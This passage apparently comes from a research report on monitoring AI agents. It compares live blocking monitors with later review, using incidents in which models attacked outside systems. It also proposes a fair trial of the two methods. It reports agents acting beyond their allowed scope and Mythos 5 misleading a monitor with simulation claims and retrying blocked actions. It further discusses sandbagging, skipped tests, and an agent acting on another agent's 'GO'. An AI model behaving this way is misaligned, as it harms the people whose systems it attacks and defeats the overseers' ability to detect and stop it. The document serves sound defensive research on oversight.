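| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so probably missed the attack |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Unreleased research model | 7% | Flagged the attack, largely because the model wrote about the harm it had done |

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's claims about a simulation misled it. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Auto mode never reads the agent's reasoning, so the same claims could not mislead it.

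In the research model's case, reading the reasoning helped the offline monitor catch the attack. The attack looked much like an ordinary security exercise, which auto mode had instructions to allow, and the offline monitor would probably have missed it too if the model had not recognised the harm and written about it. Because reading the reasoning caused one miss and probably prevented another, companies have a good reason to run one monitor with the reasoning and one without, although three incidents are too few to show how often both would miss the same incident.

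Auto mode's low block rate on the research model might still have been enough to end the session eventually. At 7%, an agent reaches 20 blocks after about 290 actions, and a person would then have to decide whether it should continue. By then, the agent might already have broken into an outside system.

Anthropic also tested the classifiers that stop its customers from using Claude for cyberattacks, and found that they would have blocked all three incidents. The classifiers were triggered by the instructions alone, probably because the instructions described an offensive security exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. Many of those turns came before the model had reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use the classifiers in such tests because they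 flag so much ordinary exercise work.

Hindsight makes some of these results look better than they are. Anthropic built the live blocking monitors after the incidents to catch this kind of behaviour, so their success shows that they work on a known problem. It did not build auto mode for this kind of failure, so auto mode's two out of three is a fairer measure of performance. Apollo Research dealt with hindsight better when it tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, because it shared only some of them with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode against the shared attacks, auto mode caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

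A replay of old records also can't show what an agent would do after a block. Anthropic restarted the sessions from some of the points where auto mode would have intervened. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Because Mythos 5 made only simple changes, Anthropic expects that auto mode would mostly have stopped it. However, Anthropic did not run enough of these experiments to say how often.

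### Harm that no single action reveals

Live checks are weakest when the harm comes from something the agent doesn't do. If an agent never runs the full set of tests, a live monitor has nothing to block, because the agent might still run them until the session ends. The same is true of sandbagging. Only a reviewer of the finished session can tell that a necessary step is missing. If the work hasn't taken effect yet, the reviewer can still prevent the harm, as in code review.

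Other harm comes from a combination of steps. OpenAI describes an agent in the Hugging Face incident that doubted whether it should run code on outside systems, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" on the message board. To recognise the problem, a monitor has to establish that no person gave this permission. Sub-agents cause a similar difficulty, because the main agent's instructions look to the classifier like a user's request. Anthropic's auto mode therefore checks each task when the main agent hands it over, and reviews the sub-agent's full action history when the sub-agent returns the work.

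A live monitor can detect some of these combinations if it tracks the whole history, but it then has more to read before each action. It also can't account for consequences that haven't happened yet.

Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows how hard it can be to judge a step while the agent is still working. The researchers there ran coding agents on routine analyses and examined the results afterwards, which is how they caught an agent that had used one fruit fly's data for a whole group.

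Another task was to label whether a walking fly's leg was on the ground or swinging forward at each moment of a video. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checked such work with a simple chart of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Someone could make this check in seconds while an agent was working, before the agent built anything on the faulty data.

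The same chart may not show a subtler error. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between the two languages can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs, and the chart looks right because its lines still alternate. A reviewer would have to compare the labels with the original frames, which is easier once the agent has finished.

Ryo's chart is a good example of the selective cues that Passi and Singh recommend. They think such cues matter even more during a session, because live monitoring overloads reviewers with information just as later auditing does, and also has a time limit. But the laboratory's team did not watch its agents continuously, so the chart isn't a test of live monitoring.

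The team also disagreed about how much to tell an agent before it starts, which Passi and Singh call steering. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the form of the result. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and code snippets. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run. The project's supervisor worried that a very detailed prompt would give away the solution, so the agent's success would be weak evidence of its ability.

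An ordinary company doesn't need to worry about giving away the solution, but someone still has to know the right method and write it down. Short instructions about limits take less work to write. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic advised evaluators to tell agents "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the network settings are wrong, while the claim about access becomes false and may lead the agent to doubt that what it sees is real.

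### A trial that would compare them fairly

None of these results compares how much harm remains after live intervention and after later review, using the same sessions and the same budget. A company could run this comparison in an isolated copy of its systems, with invented customer records and no internet access. Agents would work on realistic long tasks, and some sessions would include a planted opportunity or instruction to do harm. Researchers would randomly assign each session to one of four groups: no check, live blocking, later review, or both.

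The live check and the monitor used for review should run on the same model, and each group with a check should have the same budget for computing and staff time. Otherwise, the trial might only show that a better model or more reviewers catch more. The agents should be able to respond to a block, since an agent that finds a way round it may do as much harm as one that was never blocked. People who did not design the checks should choose the planted harms and keep them secret.

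The harms should include some that are immediate, such as a leaked address, some that build up, such as a disabled test, and some visible only in the whole session, such as a necessary check the agent never made. The researchers should decide how much weight to give each harm before the trial begins. They would then add up the harm left in each group, along with the losses from delays, abandoned work and reviewers' time. Most sessions should be harmless, because a trial full of attacks would understate the harm done by false stops.

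The trial would need about 80 bad sessions in each group to tell a recall of 60% from one of 80%. Researchers could also use the group with no check to measure how often the two methods catch the same bad sessions. In that group, the live monitor would record what it would have blocked without blocking it, and reviewers would later read the same sessions without seeing the monitor's results. If the monitor missed 40 out of 100 bad sessions, those 40 would be enough to show whether the reviewers caught closer to 80% of them or 50%.

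The lag is harder to test, because reviewers who know a trial is under way will probably work faster. The company should put the planted sessions into the reviewers' normal queue over several months, without identifying them. It should measure the time until someone takes an action that would have stopped the harm, not until a monitor raises a flag.
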